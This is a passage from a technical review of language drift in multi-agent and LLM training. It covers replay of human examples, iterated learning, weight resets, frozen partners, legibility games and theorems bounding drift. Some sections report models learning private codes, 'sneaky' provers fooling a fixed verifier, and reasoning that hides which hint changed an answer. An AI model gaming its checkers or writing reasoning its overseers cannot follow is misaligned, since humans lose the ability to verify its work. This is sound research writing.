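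A small version of the object game shows why the order matters. Objects have one property with ten values, and the human examples cover only some of the words. If agents learn those words first, they can use self-play to fill in the rest, because the task rewards them for giving each value its own word. If they start with self-play, they already have a complete code. Training on the human examples then changes only the words in those examples, so different words can end up with the same meaning.

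Supervision also had to continue. In the picture game, agents that switched permanently to self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between self-play and supervised training. Accuracy with the expert usually fell after each block of self-play, then rose past its earlier level after the next block of human examples. Lowe and colleagues interpret this as the combined effect of two constraints, in which a limited set of examples leaves many possible languages and self-play rules out those that don't work for the task.

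Even together, the two constraints left agents trained with S2P some freedom to co-adapt. When Lowe and colleagues trained 50 sets of agents from different random starts on the same 10,000 captions, the agents often disagreed about a given picture and did slightly better with their own partners than with others.

### How much the human examples should count

In the translation game, Lu and colleagues tried three values of α, all without a length cap. The row for α = 0 is the unconstrained run.

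| α | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL of the English | Image retrieval (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| 0 | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |

With α = 0.1, the English still lost about 10 points. Raising α to 1 recovered all of them, and the German fell by only 0.08 points, less than the variation between runs. Most of the unconstrained agents' drift therefore did nothing to improve their German. They could have played the game about as well while keeping their English as good as the pretrained sender's, but the task reward alone didn't lead them to do so. A trade-off appeared only when α rose from 1 to 5, which improved the English by 1.1 points but lowered the German by 2.7 points.

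Some messages became more accurate after joint training. For men in blue uniforms on a bus, the pretrained sender wrote "black uniforms", and the S2P sender corrected the colour. But the S2P sender also changed "her violin" to "his violin" in a caption about a woman. (French possessives don't show the owner's gender, so the sender has to infer it from the rest of the sentence.) For the man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the S2P sender wrote "a man's being a kind of a kind of a kind", which is no better than the pretrained sender's attempt.

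The human judges' preferences fit these examples. Those who could see the French preferred S2P to the pretrained sender in 60% of comparisons, which could be chance (p = 0.18), while those who saw only the English preferred the pretrained sender in 69%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained sender was more grammatical but translated less accurately because it had never adapted to captions.

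S2P also reduced drift in both replications by Noukhovitch and colleagues, though it somewhat reduced task performance. With transformers, English BLEU ended at 35.2, which is 5.6 points above plain REINFORCE and 1.1 below a sender that didn't train in the game. German BLEU was 32.2, a point below plain REINFORCE. With recurrent agents, S2P kept English BLEU at its starting level and lowered German BLEU by 1.8 points. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained only the sender on human examples, whereas both of Lu's agents trained on them.

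### The late collapse

Lu's table records each run when its German was best, so it doesn't show what happens if training continues. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues trained S2P agents for 200,000 steps, and the language score reproducibly and suddenly collapsed after about 150,000. The runs by Noukhovitch's team lasted only 40,000 to 50,000 steps, so they could easily have stopped before such a collapse.

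Lu and colleagues write in their main text that giving the human examples more weight (a larger α) only delays the collapse and also lowers the task score. In the caption to their curves, however, they allow that a larger α might "delay or remove" the collapse. A high enough weight may therefore prevent it for as long as anyone trains, but the German translations would be worse.

To look for the cause, they compared the sender's gradients from the two losses. Call these g_task and g_human. The cosine between them,

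cos = (g_task · g_human) / (|g_task| |g_human|)

is 1 if both losses push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Early in training it hovered around zero. It turned negative at the same point where the English collapsed.

Opposed gradients could do harm in a simple way. A small step of plain gradient descent, of size η, changes the loss on human text by about

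−η · (α|g_human|² + g_task · g_human)

The α term always lowers the loss on human-written examples. When the two gradients conflict, g_task · g_human is negative and raises this loss, which increases overall once the product falls below −α|g_human|². A larger α lowers that threshold, so the gradients must conflict more strongly before the loss rises, which would explain the delay.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the gradients conflict because the human examples don't match the task. TED talks and photo captions use words with quite different frequencies, so a change that improves the sender's captions may make it worse at talks. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation in time, and they acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear. The collapse could equally have caused the conflict. Once a sender starts writing bad English, the human examples pull it back towards good English, against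 whatever the task had been reinforcing, and this alone would make the cosine between the gradients negative. Replaying human translations of captions instead of talks, and checking whether the English still collapses, would test the mismatch explanation directly.

Besides the problem of mismatch, agents may overfit a fixed set of examples. In the Lewis game, where the human data covered just ten objects, the language score of S2P agents became unstable near the end of training, which Lu and colleagues think may be due to overfitting.

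### Learning from a teacher instead of from people

The countermeasure that Lu's team switched off partway through training, after which the drift returned, was seeded iterated learning (SIL). It uses no human text after pretraining. Each round starts from a pair of agents called students and has four steps:

1. Copy both students. The copies, called teachers, train jointly on the game for 4,000 steps with nothing to prevent drift.
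2. The teacher sender translates French captions into English, taking the most probable word each time.
3. The student sender trains on these translations for 200 steps.
4. The student receiver plays the game with the new student sender for 300 steps, while the sender's weights stay fixed.

The students then start the next round, and new copies of them replace the teachers.

The idea comes from Simon Kirby's research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who sees limited examples can pick up regular patterns but tends to miss irregular ones. Drifted usages are often irregular, like "punk", which Lee's sender used for only some of the children. If the imitation phase is short, the student may learn the teacher's better translations without most of its irregular usages.

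Some of the evidence supports this. After most rounds, the student's English had a lower NLL than its teacher's. In the Lewis game, long imitation did no harm when the students learned from the teacher's chosen words, but it lowered the language score when they copied the teacher's full probabilities for every word, which carry more detail.

But SIL would not remove a change that the teacher makes consistently. If a teacher always translated the word for "child" as "punk", the student would learn the new meaning. English has an advantage only because the students start out with it. Lu and colleagues also tried resetting the students to the pretrained weights, which would have kept them closer to English, but the task score soon stopped improving.

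In the translation game, SIL (labeled NIL in the results table) scored 28.29 in German and 29.4 in English. The German score was the best of any method tested, and the English score was as good as at the start. Image retrieval was unchanged at 21.7%, and the NLL fell to 2.15, so the messages were more probable as human captions than the pretrained sender's.

In the follow-up study, Lu and colleagues found a weakness in SIL by measuring how probable human translations are under the sender. This reverses the NLL test, which measures how probable the sender's sentences are under a model of human text. SIL did much worse than S2P on the reversed measure. Its sentences looked human, but the sender gave low probability to many sentences that people write. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of human data. Imitating a single translation per caption probably makes the problem worse, since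 the student never learns that a sentence could be put another way.

More seriously, SIL has not replicated. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with Lu's team for many months and could not reproduce the central result, that a student can outperform the teacher it imitates. With recurrent agents, SIL lowered English BLEU from 32.6 to 27.7 and reached only 24.3 in German, so it was worse than plain REINFORCE on both scores. With transformers, it was again worse on both, and the English score also varied a great deal between runs.

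*RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting in single models, gives another reason for doubt. In that study, a model that learned to imitate the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning ended up with the same trade-off between new skill and forgetting as the original. SIL deliberately cuts imitation short, which might explain the difference.

### Combining the two

S2P keeps the human examples, but its gradients may conflict. SIL separates task training from imitation but drifts away from human text. Supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL) adds the human examples to the teacher's training and leaves the student's imitation unchanged.

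| Method | Loss while playing the game | Loss during the sender's imitation |
|---|---|---|
| S2P | L_task + α · L_human | no imitation phase |
| SIL | L_task | cross-entropy on the teacher's messages |
| SSIL | L_task + α · L_human | cross-entropy on the teacher's messages |

The student sender therefore learns from text that the human examples have already influenced, without having to satisfy two losses at once.

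With α = 0.5, SSIL matched the other two methods in German, ended with the highest English BLEU, and did not collapse within 200,000 steps. The cosine between the teacher's gradients did not turn negative. SSIL gave human translations higher probability than SIL did, but lower than S2P did. Replaying human text slows training. Running 200,000 steps took 24 hours with S2P or SSIL, compared with 18 hours with SIL and 17 with no countermeasure.

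Lu and colleagues also tried training the student on a mix of human examples and the teacher's translations. This was unstable and sensitive to the proportions, and even the best version did worse than SSIL. They suggest that having two kinds of English in one training set interferes with the regularising effect of imitation. SSIL still needs an independent test, because all the evidence for it comes from the team whose SIL results Noukhovitch's team could not reproduce.

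### Resetting the weights

In 2023, Noukhovitch's team applied a method called Elastic Reset to the translation game. Like SIL, it lets the agents drift for a while before correcting them, but it changes their weights directly, with no imitation phase. At the first reset, English BLEU jumped and German BLEU dipped. German BLEU recovered within 5,000 steps, while English BLEU did not fall back to its earlier level.

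At the end of training, Elastic Reset scored 0.7 points higher than S2P in German and 1.1 points higher in English. It needs only a copy of the pretrained weights, which is an advantage when the pretraining data is huge or unavailable. The timing of the resets matters, though, and Noukhovitch and colleagues chose it by judging when a model had begun to overfit.

Elastic Reset was also tested on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to give answers that a model of human preferences rated highly. Before this training, the model solved 11.0% of problems on the HumanEval programming test at its first attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduced that to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset kept it at 11.0% and earned a slightly higher reward. The model had no partner, so the result concerns forgetting, not co-adaptation.

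### Replay in large language models

Developers of large language models have used the S2P loss for years, mostly to preserve general abilities. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022, they added ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning. The online notes *instruct gpt* reproduce the objective, which the model maximises:

average of R(x, y) + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

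Here R(x, y) is the reward after the usual KL penalty. The last term plays the same role as the human examples in S2P, with γ in place of α. It was meant to reverse a drop in scores on public language benchmarks.

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a more recent trillion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning stage covers many kinds of task. According to a summary also titled *Kimi K2*, this stage adds a loss on hand-picked examples to keep the model from forgetting them.

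*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared several ways to preserve a model's abilities during training on human feedback, including replay, KL penalties and averaging the weights from before and after training. Averaging gave a better balance between reward and forgetting than replay or the other methods in nearly every comparison, which fits the success of Elastic Reset.

Supervised training can protect English if the examples are in English, and Sullivan and Koller proved that it puts a finite bound on drift. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training on the same new task, because the model learns from its own output. *RL's Razor* (2025) links forgetting to how far the model moves from its starting point in KL divergence, whatever the training method. These findings don't count against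 S2P, because the supervised examples in both studies teach the new task, whereas those in S2P come from the old one.

A model can also generate the examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a very small model learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another. Replaying examples that the model had generated itself eliminated its forgetting of earlier tasks. The researchers conclude that a model's own samples can replace real pretraining data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the original training data with text generated by the unmodified starting model. In SIL, by contrast, the teachers generate their examples after training on the game, when they may already have drifted.

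Replay can even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that adding generic text made small models learn up to 1.87 times as much from each example of the target domain. In models with 8 billion parameters, it raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Lu's agents also scored 0.3 points higher in German with α = 0.1 than with no human examples, but this gain was smaller than the variation between the S2P runs.

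All these versions of S2P fix the share of human text in advance, and the late collapse suggests that a share that works for 100,000 steps may not work for 200,000. *Replay on Demand* (2026) proposes adjusting the share during training. Its method selects new and old examples for a single training budget, ranking new ones by how much the model can still learn from them and old ones by how much it has forgotten. The amount of replay rose as forgetting appeared, and the results matched or beat those of carefully tuned fixed mixtures. The experiments used single models learning a new domain. Preventing drift would be harder with a co-adapting partner, because the method can only respond to forgetting that shows up on the old examples, and a sender could drift on captions while still translating talks well.

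## Freezing the sender or the receiver

A length cap, a language-model reward and an image ranker all affect what the sender writes, but they don't control how the receiver interprets it. In joint training, the receiver keeps learning whatever interpretation brings reward. Scores computed from the messages alone don't measure how much this matters, so Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the receiver with people.

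### People in the receiver's place

The pictures in the game come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of 10,000 cartoons with about six human captions each. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver picks the target, the picture the sender described, and −1 if it picks the other. The results below are for difficult pairs, in which the two pictures look alike.

Ordinary English works well in this game if someone chooses the caption with care. People who received a random human caption of the target were right in 81% of difficult rounds. When another person had picked the caption after seeing both pictures, they were right in 97%. (Each figure comes from 50 rounds.)

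Lazaridou and colleagues then trained several senders, each with its own receiver, and collected 400 human judgements per sender. One sender learned its own code from scratch. The others started from a captioner, a network trained on human captions to describe pictures. Reward fine-tuning adjusts the captioner's weights to win the game, with or without a KL penalty. Multi-task training is a form of S2P because it adds a loss on human captions, with a weight of 0.1. The rerankers keep the captioner frozen, draw 20 captions from it and learn only which one to send.

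| Sender | Success with its own receiver | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner, not trained on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82% | 62% |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Multi-task training | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner, product-of-experts reranker | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioner, noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 86% |

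With 400 judgements, sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so the difference between 69% and 71% means little. The larger differences are harder to attribute to sampling error. People did better with the captioner that had never played the game than with any sender whose captioning weights changed during play, even though training had made those senders more successful with their partners.

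Giving more weight to human captions did not make the multi-task sender easier for people to understand. When Lazaridou and colleagues raised the weight of the captioning loss from 0.1 to 1, the average log-probability of the sender's messages under a language model rose from −18.1 to −10.7, a large gain in fluency. But people were right 69% of the time, no more often than before. The human examples were captions from the same collection of pictures, so the mismatch between talks and captions that hurt S2P in the translation game can't explain this result.

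The noisy-channel reranker did best with people. It gives each candidate caption the score

score = p(caption | target) × p(target | caption, both pictures)

The first probability comes from the captioner. The second comes from the sender's model of how a receiver would choose, which the sender learns from the reward. Suppose "Mike has a hat" has a probability of 0.10 but fits both pictures, so a receiver would have to guess. Its score is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. A caption with a probability of 0.06 that would lead the receiver to the target 95% of the time scores higher, at 0.06 × 0.95 = 0.057.

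The rerankers outperform the fine-tuned senders partly because they have more information. A reranker sees both pictures, whereas the fine-tuned captioner sees only the target and learns about the other picture indirectly, through the reward. But the untrained captioner doesn't see the other picture either, and people still did better with it than with the fine-tuned senders.

Semantic drift can still occur when the captioner is frozen. The product-of-experts reranker in the table, which ignores the probability the captioner assigns to each caption, sometimes sent sentences such as "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" to mean the ground. A reranker can learn to pick one of the captioner's mistakes repeatedly until the misused word takes on a new meaning.

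### A private code made of human captions

To separate pragmatic drift from the other kinds, Lazaridou and colleagues let the sender choose only among captions that people had written for the target, and varied how much of the two agents could learn. They trained the reranker and the receiver's language network in every run, and the image encoders only in some.

| Parts trained besides the receiver's language network | Own receiver | People | Difference |
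|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Reranker and sender's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 points |
| Reranker and both image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 points |

As more parts were trained, the partner agent's performance improved, while people's performance got slightly worse. The caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, comes from this experiment.

Even a handful of approved sentences leaves room for such a code. A choice among five captions can carry log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and the receiver needs only one bit to choose between two pictures. If the sender mentions the hat only when the target is the darker picture, the receiver can learn to pick the darker one when the hat is mentioned. Trainable image networks probably make this easier, because the agents can then learn to detect details that no person would think to mention.

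Replaying human captions would not help much against such a code, because the sender already uses human captions. The private part is when the sender uses a sentence and what the receiver infers from it.

The evidence that the partner improved is stronger than the evidence that people did worse. The fall in human success from 92% to 88% is about two standard errors if each figure again rests on 400 judgements. The difference between partner and human success is also only a rough measure of pragmatic drift, because people understand plain English better than these receivers do. With randomly chosen human captions, where the sender has nothing to learn and can't develop a code, people scored 81% and the receiver trained on those captions scored 74%. The partner and people could therefore score equally even if the messages carried some private meaning.

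### Splitting the objective

In 2022, Rita, Tallec and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication*, worked out what a learning receiver contributes to the training objective. In their game, the sender sees an object x and sends a message m, and the receiver gives each possible object a probability ρ(x | m). Both agents minimise the average of −log ρ(x | m), which splits exactly into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average of KL(ρ\*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m))

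The information term, H(X | M), measures how much uncertainty about the object remains once the message is known. It is zero if every message refers to a single object. The co-adaptation term, the KL divergence, measures how far the actual receiver's reading is from ρ\*, the best possible reading of this sender's messages given exact knowledge of when the sender uses each one.

Suppose the object is a child or a dog, equally often, and the sender calls the child "punk" and the dog "dog". The messages are unambiguous, so the information term is zero. If the receiver assigns a 100% probability to the dog when it receives "dog", but only 25% to the child when it receives "punk", the co-adaptation term is ½ × ln 4, about 0.69. The sender can reduce this term by going back to "child", but the receiver can reduce it just as well by learning the new meaning of "punk", which removes the pressure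 on the sender to change.

When the receiver is frozen, only the sender can remove the mismatch in how the two agents use words, by using them as the receiver already interprets them. A receiver trained with a frozen sender can also bring the co-adaptation term to zero, but it can't resolve ambiguity in the messages.

### A receiver that does not learn

Lazaridou and colleagues built a receiver for the picture game. For each target, a simple program chose the human caption that shared the fewest words with the captions of the other picture. They trained the receiver on these captions and then froze it. When they paired it with the senders trained with other receivers, its choices significantly predicted human success.

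They then retrained four of the senders with this receiver supplying the reward.

| Sender | People, after training with a learning receiver | Fixed receiver, after training with it | People, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Multi-task training | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 88% | 87% |

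The fixed receiver improved the fine-tuned sender, although people still did slightly better with the untrained captioner. It did not improve the multi-task sender, so Lazaridou and colleagues' statement that it improved the weaker models is only partly right. The noisy-channel reranker had little room to improve.

After training with a learning receiver, the multi-task sender scored 71% with both the fixed receiver and people. After training against the fixed receiver, it scored 80% with that receiver but 68% with people. The fixed receiver hadn't changed, so the sender must have found wordings that worked on this particular network but not on people. A fixed receiver can't prevent this, and this one stopped being a good measure of human understanding once the sender was trained against it.

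### A sender that does not learn

Both teams that studied the translation game also ran it with the sender frozen after pretraining, so that only the receiver learned. German BLEU rose from 16.30 to 22.37 in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, and from 15.68 to 22.02 in the one by Lu and colleagues. The language score cannot fall in such a run because the sender writes the same English as before.

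Freezing the sender protected the English but lowered the German scores considerably. Unconstrained joint training reached 24.51 in Lee's experiment and 27.11 in Lu's. The receiver's learning alone accounted for about three quarters of the gain in Lee's experiment and a little over half in Lu's. In Lu's runs, S2P did better than freezing because it kept the English as good with almost no loss in German.

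Freezing the sender also preserves its errors. The sender learned English from talks and never adapts to captions, so it keeps describing blue uniforms as black. When the message gives the wrong colour, the receiver can at best guess the right one, which is an effect of the information term.

Freezing the sender keeps its messages the same, but the receiver can still learn to interpret them differently. For a dog looking at a camera, Lu's pretrained sender wrote that the dog was coming "to look at the goal", presumably because French *objectif* means both a lens and a goal. A receiver that sees this error often enough could learn to translate "goal" as the German for "camera". The German translation would improve and English BLEU would stay the same, but the agents would be using "goal" in a way that English speakers don't. Neither team checked whether this happened.

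### Restarting the receiver

Resetting the receiver and training it again is a middle option between freezing it and training it continuously. Rita and colleagues tried this with agents that started with no human language. The agents trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each defined by six properties that could each take ten values.

When the receiver learned alongside the sender, the co-adaptation term kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The sender's messages identified new objects unambiguously, but the receiver had overfit to the training objects and could not decode them. In another version, the researchers reinitialized the receiver with random weights after every sender update and trained it only until its results on held-out objects stopped improving. To compare the resulting codes, they trained a new receiver on each and measured how well it recovered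 the properties of unseen objects. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.95. The code also became more regular, with similar objects getting more similar messages.

Stopping the sender from adjusting to its receiver altogether can make its codes generalise worse. When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation term from the sender's objective, generalisation fell by about 15 percentage points. The pressure to be understood helped as long as the receiver had not memorised the sender's habits.

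A code can be regular without being human language, and fresh receivers, like the students in SIL, would not remove a consistent change of meaning. If the agents start with English, the fresh receiver would presumably have to as well.

### Training language models for weaker readers

Current reasoning models raise another form of the same problem, because a weaker model or a person may need to use the reasoning they write before answering. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg (2026) had weaker models complete tasks using unfinished reasoning from 12 such models. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the highest-scoring models were among the least useful to the weaker models.

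Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model at OpenAI to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a much smaller model to check. The large model is the sender, and the small one is a receiver whose only action is a score for how convincing the solution is. Training runs in rounds:

1. The receiver learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by senders from earlier rounds.
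2. The receiver's weights stay fixed while the sender trains. In half of the cases, the prompt tells the sender to be helpful, and it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the other half, it has to be "sneaky", and earns reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.

The receiver does change between rounds, but it is trained to judge whether each solution is correct, regardless of which verdict the sender's training favours. The receiver is therefore not rewarded for adopting a private convention that makes a wrong solution look right.

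Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the sender was trained only for correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. The helpful sender's solutions stayed as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This is better evidence than most work in the area offers, because the judges were people who had taken no part in the training.

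Training worked when the receiver's pretraining had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the sender's. With a receiver ten times smaller than that range, training was unstable and legibility poor. With one as large as the sender, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues allow that better settings might have fixed both problems. They also found that a sender rewarded only for convincing a fixed receiver could learn to fool it, though larger receivers and those from later rounds took longer to fool. The multi-task sender in the picture game had exploited its fixed receiver in much the same way, without being instructed to deceive it.

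*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the problem-solving model fixed and trains another model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. This resembles the frozen captioner with a reranker, since the system stores its knowledge and its way of expressing that knowledge in separate weights. The rewritten solutions looked clearer and accuracy did not drop, but no human study has measured the improvement.

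### A frozen partner that shares the writing

In *tandem training*, the weaker model has to continue the text as well as read it. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, paired a model under training with a weaker, frozen one. A coin toss decides which of them writes each new word, and the trained model earns a reward if the finished solution is correct. If the trained model writes something that the frozen model can't continue correctly, both fail.

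In the main experiment, the trained model was a specialist in school mathematics that wrote its calculations in a special notation with double angle brackets, which its partner did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of the specialist's answers containing the notation fell from 99% to zero. Its accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the partner's 24%. When the specialist trained by the same method without a partner, the notation stayed in 99% of its answers.

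However, the training made whole successful solutions more probable, including the partner's words, so the specialist was partly imitating its partner. In further runs, West and colleagues reduced the weight of the partner's words. The notation still disappeared, but accuracy fell less.

The trained model adopts whatever language its partner uses. When West and colleagues prompted the partner in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the trained model switched from English to that language within 80 updates. A frozen partner therefore keeps the trained model writing in English only if the partner writes in English. West and colleagues suggest that training both models might need extra anchoring "to prevent private codes from emerging".

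In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used a frozen copy of the starting model as its partner. They trained the model only on its own words, so it did not directly imitate the partner. They switched writers between words, not sentences, because a model can avoid a sentence-level switch by never ending its sentence, much as the unconstrained sender in the translation game never ended its messages.

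In the tests, the two models took turns writing whole steps of reasoning. The scores below are the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution in four attempts.

| Training | Alone | Taking turns with the frozen model | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3% |
| With a weak KL penalty | 55.2 | 52.1 | 94.3% |
| With a strong KL penalty | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0% |
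| Tandem training | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8% |

The KL penalty pulls the model towards the same frozen copy, so the comparison is a fair test of whether closeness to a reference is enough. A weak penalty made no difference, while with a strong one the model was easier to work with but solved fewer problems. The scores have standard errors of about two points, so the overall ranking is more convincing than any single difference.

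Jiao and colleagues point out that a successful handover does not prove that the partner understood anything, because the partner may have corrected a mistake or solved part of the problem itself. Their study had no human readers, and a copy of the starting model may follow reasoning that a person would find obscure.

Using several readers can make a sender rely less on the quirks of any one. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after a quarter, half and three quarters of its length and gave each piece to three other models to finish. The reward was the number of times they reached the sender's own answer, right or wrong. An automatic rater rated the resulting reasoning slightly clearer, but training with this reward alone lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 3.2 points on average,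 and recovering it required separate training on correct answers.

The final model does not seem to have made much use of an obvious shortcut, giving away the answer in the opening lines. On three of four benchmarks, it depended more than the original model on having its whole reasoning to answer correctly.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested whether the variety of readers mattered by replacing the three readers with three copies of the sender. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model less often disclosed that a hint in the question had changed its answer, one of their tests of honest reasoning. With a single reader drawn at random from the pool for each problem, accuracy fell below the original model's. Because the reader still varied between problems, the loss may come from a noisier reward as much as from a lack of variety.

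## What holding to human language costs in task performance

The simplest reason to expect readable language to reduce task performance is that a constraint on messages removes options, so the best pair of agents that obeys it can't outscore the best pair that is free to ignore it. DeepSeek's engineers had a similar worry when they trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned only from rewards for the right answer in the right format. They skipped training on human solutions because human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

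The opposite view is that a constraint may raise the agents' score, because training seldom finds the best pair and the constraint keeps agents away from fragile private codes. There is some evidence for each view. Lee's agents scored highest in German when the reward included both a language model and an image ranker, and Toquebiau and colleagues got better results from agents that learned human words than from agents that invented their own. But Lu's agents lost 2.7 points of German BLEU when the weight on human examples rose from 1 to 5.

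Both views can be right, since one concerns the highest possible score and the other the score that training actually reaches.

### Three theorems about drift and reward

Sullivan and Koller approached the highest possible score mathematically. They study a single language model that reads a question x, writes some reasoning z and gives an answer y. They define its language drift as

LD(π) = average over x of KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))

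where π is the model and P is the distribution of what people would write. Nobody knows P, but the proofs need only assume that it is fixed and gives every possible text some probability, however small. The divergence runs from people to the model, so it is large when the model hardly ever produces things that people do write.

Their first theorem is that a reward for the correct answer alone puts no limit on drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that writes whatever reasoning people are least likely to write, then gives the right answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting one never lowers the reward, but the probability of all other reasoning shrinks towards zero and the drift grows without limit.

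The second theorem gives supervised training a finite limit. If the loss on a fixed distribution of examples never rises, the model has to keep some probability on everything in that distribution. The limit may be enormous, though, because it grows with the largest ratio of a text's probability among people to its probability in the training data. The proof requires only that the training distribution give every text some probability, so even a dataset of near-gibberish would have a finite limit.

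By the third theorem, for any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward puts all its probability on one answer to each question. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within some limit raises the reward, so the mixture must lie outside that limit. Its drift is still finite, so a looser limit allows it.

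Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't hold drift down during this kind of training without also holding down performance.

### Drift in three small models

Their experiments concern the first two theorems. They trained Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions. Each model learned either from the human solutions or from a reward for the right answer, with five random seeds per method.

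To measure legibility, the researchers cut each solution off at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models then guessed the answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, models from the other four runs of the same kind replaced the chat models.

Each legibility figure below is the area between two curves, one for each training method. A negative number means the reward-trained model's solutions were harder to follow.

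| Model | Accuracy, reward only | Accuracy, human solutions | Legibility difference | Same, at matched accuracy | Legibility difference with sister runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller think Qwen escaped because the task wasn't new to it. Before training, its first answer was often right, but it then went on to make up another question and answer that too, and only the last answer counted. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could hardly solve the problems, so they had to find new behaviour, and their writing changed as they did.

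This is plausible, but it rests on three models, and Qwen was also far better at maths than the other two. The comparison favours the supervised models, because they had learned to write like the human solutions, and it doesn't show how legible any of the models was before training.

The drift was mild. For a question about a dog whose grooming costs $100 before a 30% discount, Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" and still arrived at $70. In another solution, it needed to subtract 2 from 25 but wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A person can work out what these lines should have been, much as a receiver learns that "punk" means "child".

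The sister runs of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following each other after reward training than after supervised training, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. Some of this gap is expected, since the supervised runs were all trained on the same solutions.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of this tests the theorem about cost. If anything, the accuracies suggest a benefit instead of a cost. In the two models that drifted, the supervised runs were both easier to follow and more accurate.

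### What the cost theorem leaves open

A small example shows how little the theorem may demand. Suppose people reason correctly about some problem but write down a particular wrong number at the end one time in ten. A model writes exactly the same reasoning, with the same probabilities, and makes the slip with probability e. Its drift is

0.9 ln(0.9 / (1 − e)) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / e)

The measured drift is 0 if the model makes errors as often as people do, 0.14 if it makes one in a hundred tries, and 0.37 if it makes one in a thousand. It goes to infinity as the model's error rate goes to zero, even though the wording of the reasoning has not changed. A limit on drift therefore lowers the best attainable reward here, as the theorem requires, but a limit of 1 still allows an error rate below two in a million.

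Sullivan and Koller count it as drift even if only the answers change. Their example is a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model wrote the same mistaken reasoning as people but then gave the right answer, its reasoning would no longer mean what it means when people write it.

If one person in a thousand can solve a problem, a model could also get it right by writing that person's solution every time. A reader could follow every line, but the model's drift would be very large because it would almost never write what the other 999 people write. The definition of drift treats dropping human mistakes the same as dropping human language.

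It helps to split the drift on each question into two parts:

KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x)) = KL(P(z | x) ‖ π(z | x)) + average over human z of KL(P(y | x, z) ‖ π(y | x, z))

The first part measures how much the reasoning has changed, and the second measures how differently the model answers when given human reasoning. The theorem bounds only their sum. Its proof holds for a perfect model whatever reasoning the model writes, even if that reasoning has the same distribution as people's. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that limiting only the change in the reasoning would reduce reward.

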